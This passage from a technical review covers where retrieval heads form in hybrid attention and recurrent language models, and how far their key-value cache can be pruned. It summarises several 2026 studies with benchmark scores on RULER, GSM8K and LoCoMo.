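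At 256,000 tokens, the longer-trained hybrid scored 94.5 on single needles and 52.7 on needles among similar ones. The original model scored zero on both because its normal range is 32,000 tokens. It scored 40.2 and 14.2 with YaRN, a standard method for extending a model's range. Part of the hybrid's improvement must come from other changes, since Tan and colleagues also replaced the position encoding in its attention heads.

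The hybrid got worse at mathematics, scoring 52.8 on GSM8K compared with 69.5 for the original. Those problems are short, so lost access to very distant text is an unlikely cause. The original's score also fell, to 60.0, when it was adapted with YaRN, which leaves every attention head in place, so adapting a model to long texts can itself do damage. On the other three harder tests, the hybrid stayed within two points of the original or beat it.

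### Where retrieval heads form

If retraining can move retrieval to other heads, a model trained from scratch should develop retrieval heads wherever its design and training allow. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids with up to 0.66 billion parameters that alternated full-attention layers with more efficient ones. The more efficient layers used either a sliding window of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens or one of three recurrent designs.

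After training, researchers limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers made the models much worse at predicting words that depend on distant text, while limiting the sliding-window or recurrent layers had little effect. This was inevitable for the sliding-window layers, because their windows were already no larger than the limit. The recurrent layers could have carried information from any distance, but the trained models made little use of this ability.

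The window size affected when retrieval heads formed. In the model with 2,048-token windows, the two strongest retrieval heads kept spreading their attention widely long after those in the other models had learned to focus on the needle. Qiao and colleagues call this "Large-Window Laziness". A large window already contains most of what helps to predict the next word, so training does little to make the full-attention layers look further back. With a 128-token window, the model needs those layers much more often. The differences between designs shrank with more training, so a retrieval-head count from a partly trained model may reflect its training progress more than the task.

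The models with small windows scored about as well as or better than those with full attention throughout, even though half their layers never had access to distant text. At 16,000 tokens, the larger model scored 46.1 on RULER with 128-token windows in half of its layers and 47.2 with full attention in all of them. The smaller model, with 0.22 billion parameters, scored 35.3 with the windows and 25.1 without them. This suggests that the task does not need full attention in every layer, but the scores are low and larger models might behave differently.

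Qiao and colleagues found no benefit from mixing the two kinds of attention within each layer, but HydraHead performed better with such mixing. The models' starting points may explain the difference. HydraHead converts an existing model whose retrieval heads are already scattered over many layers, so keeping full attention in whole layers wastes space on other heads. A model trained from scratch can develop retrieval heads in whichever layers have full attention.

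### Competition between layers

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* that recurrent layers can also prevent retrieval heads from forming. They trained a tiny model with two recurrent and two attention layers to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. The recurrent layers learned retrieval first. This reduced the model's errors, which weakened the training signal that would have taught the attention layers to retrieve.

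When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers' weights partway through training, retrieval in the attention layers rose sharply. If they froze the weights before step 125 and unfroze them later, retrieval stayed in the attention layers and improved further. If they froze them after that step, retrieval moved back to the recurrent layers once the weights were unfrozen. Retrieval can therefore end up in different layers of the same architecture, depending on which layers learned it first.

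They applied this to ordinary language models by freezing the recurrent layers early in training. In a model with 510 million parameters, they then trained gates like DuoAttention's to find the heads that need full context. They found three such heads in the model with the early freeze and one in the ordinarily trained model. Masking the other attention heads barely affected retrieval in either model. The freeze also raised the RULER score from 25.3 to 29.4 at 510 million parameters and from 32.8 to 36.0 at one billion.

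The count of one retrieval head here partly reflects how the model learned, so it doesn't show that the task needs only one. The model with three retrieval heads did the task better.

Shen and colleagues found that recurrent layers take over retrieval, which seems to conflict with Qiao and colleagues' finding that these layers carry little distant information. The amount of training may explain part of the difference. Qiao and colleagues tested models trained on 1,000 tokens per parameter, while Shen and colleagues used about 20 for their language models, so the attention layers in Qiao and colleagues' models had far more training in which to catch up on retrieval. The two studies also used different types and numbers of recurrent layers.

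### What remains to be cut in a hybrid

Qwen3.6-27B already has few heads with a growing cache. According to Qwen's model card, 16 of its 64 layers use full attention, with four KV heads each, and the other 48 use Gated DeltaNet. It therefore has 64 KV heads with a growing cache, compared with 256 if every layer used full attention.

Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadWiseKV*, tested how much more of the cache could be removed without retraining. Each of the 64 heads keeps either the latest 8,000, 16,000 or 32,000 tokens or the entire text. For each head, the method picks the shortest window at which the average cosine similarity between the head's output and its output with the full cache is at least 0.995. It works through the layers in order, with the earlier cuts already in place, so that each head is tested on the kind of input it will receive in use.

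At 128,000 tokens, this method keeps 68.95% of the remaining cache. The next table compares it with others at the same budget. The RULER scores cover five needle tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and LoCoMo tests memory of long conversations.

| Method | RULER needles | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 100.00 | 94.55 |
| HeadWiseKV | 99.65 | 94.55 |
| Ada-KV | 92.83 | 94.22 |
| DuoAttention | 88.58 | 82.60 |
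| StreamingLLM | 83.88 | 82.40 |
| HeadKV-R2 | 39.65 | 94.22 |

HeadKV-R2's RULER score is surprisingly low, given that the method did well on LongBench with a far smaller share of the cache. This may be partly because of how Xie and colleagues adapted it to this model, so the table supports HeadWiseKV more strongly than it counts against the other methods.

We can also use the budget to estimate roughly how many heads kept the full text. At 128,000 tokens, the three windows hold 1/16, 1/8 and 1/4 of the text, so between 38 and 42 of the 64 remaining heads must keep all of it to reach a budget of 68.95%. That is about 60% to 66% of those heads, but only 15% to 16% of the 256 that the model would have with full attention in every layer.

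These 38 to 42 heads are not a minimum, because the similarity rule protects any head whose output would change, whether or not the change affects an answer. Xie and colleagues also didn't test a smaller budget on this model, and accuracy had barely fallen at this one. However, the RULER average includes texts of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, where the method removes nothing. If the whole loss occurred at 128,000 tokens, it would be about two points there.

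Total memory use fell by only 8.6% at 112,000 tokens, because the model's weights take up most of the memory. The saving still increased the maximum text length that fit on one graphics card from 114,000 to 161,000 tokens.

The amount of cache that can be cut varies among other hybrids. With the same similarity threshold, Qwen3.5-9B kept 58% of its remaining cache and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B kept 74%. Their RULER scores fell by less than a point, but their LoCoMo scores fell by 1.6 and 2.1 points. Gemma4-31B kept 92%, so about nine in ten of its remaining full-attention heads still needed the whole text to pass the similarity test.
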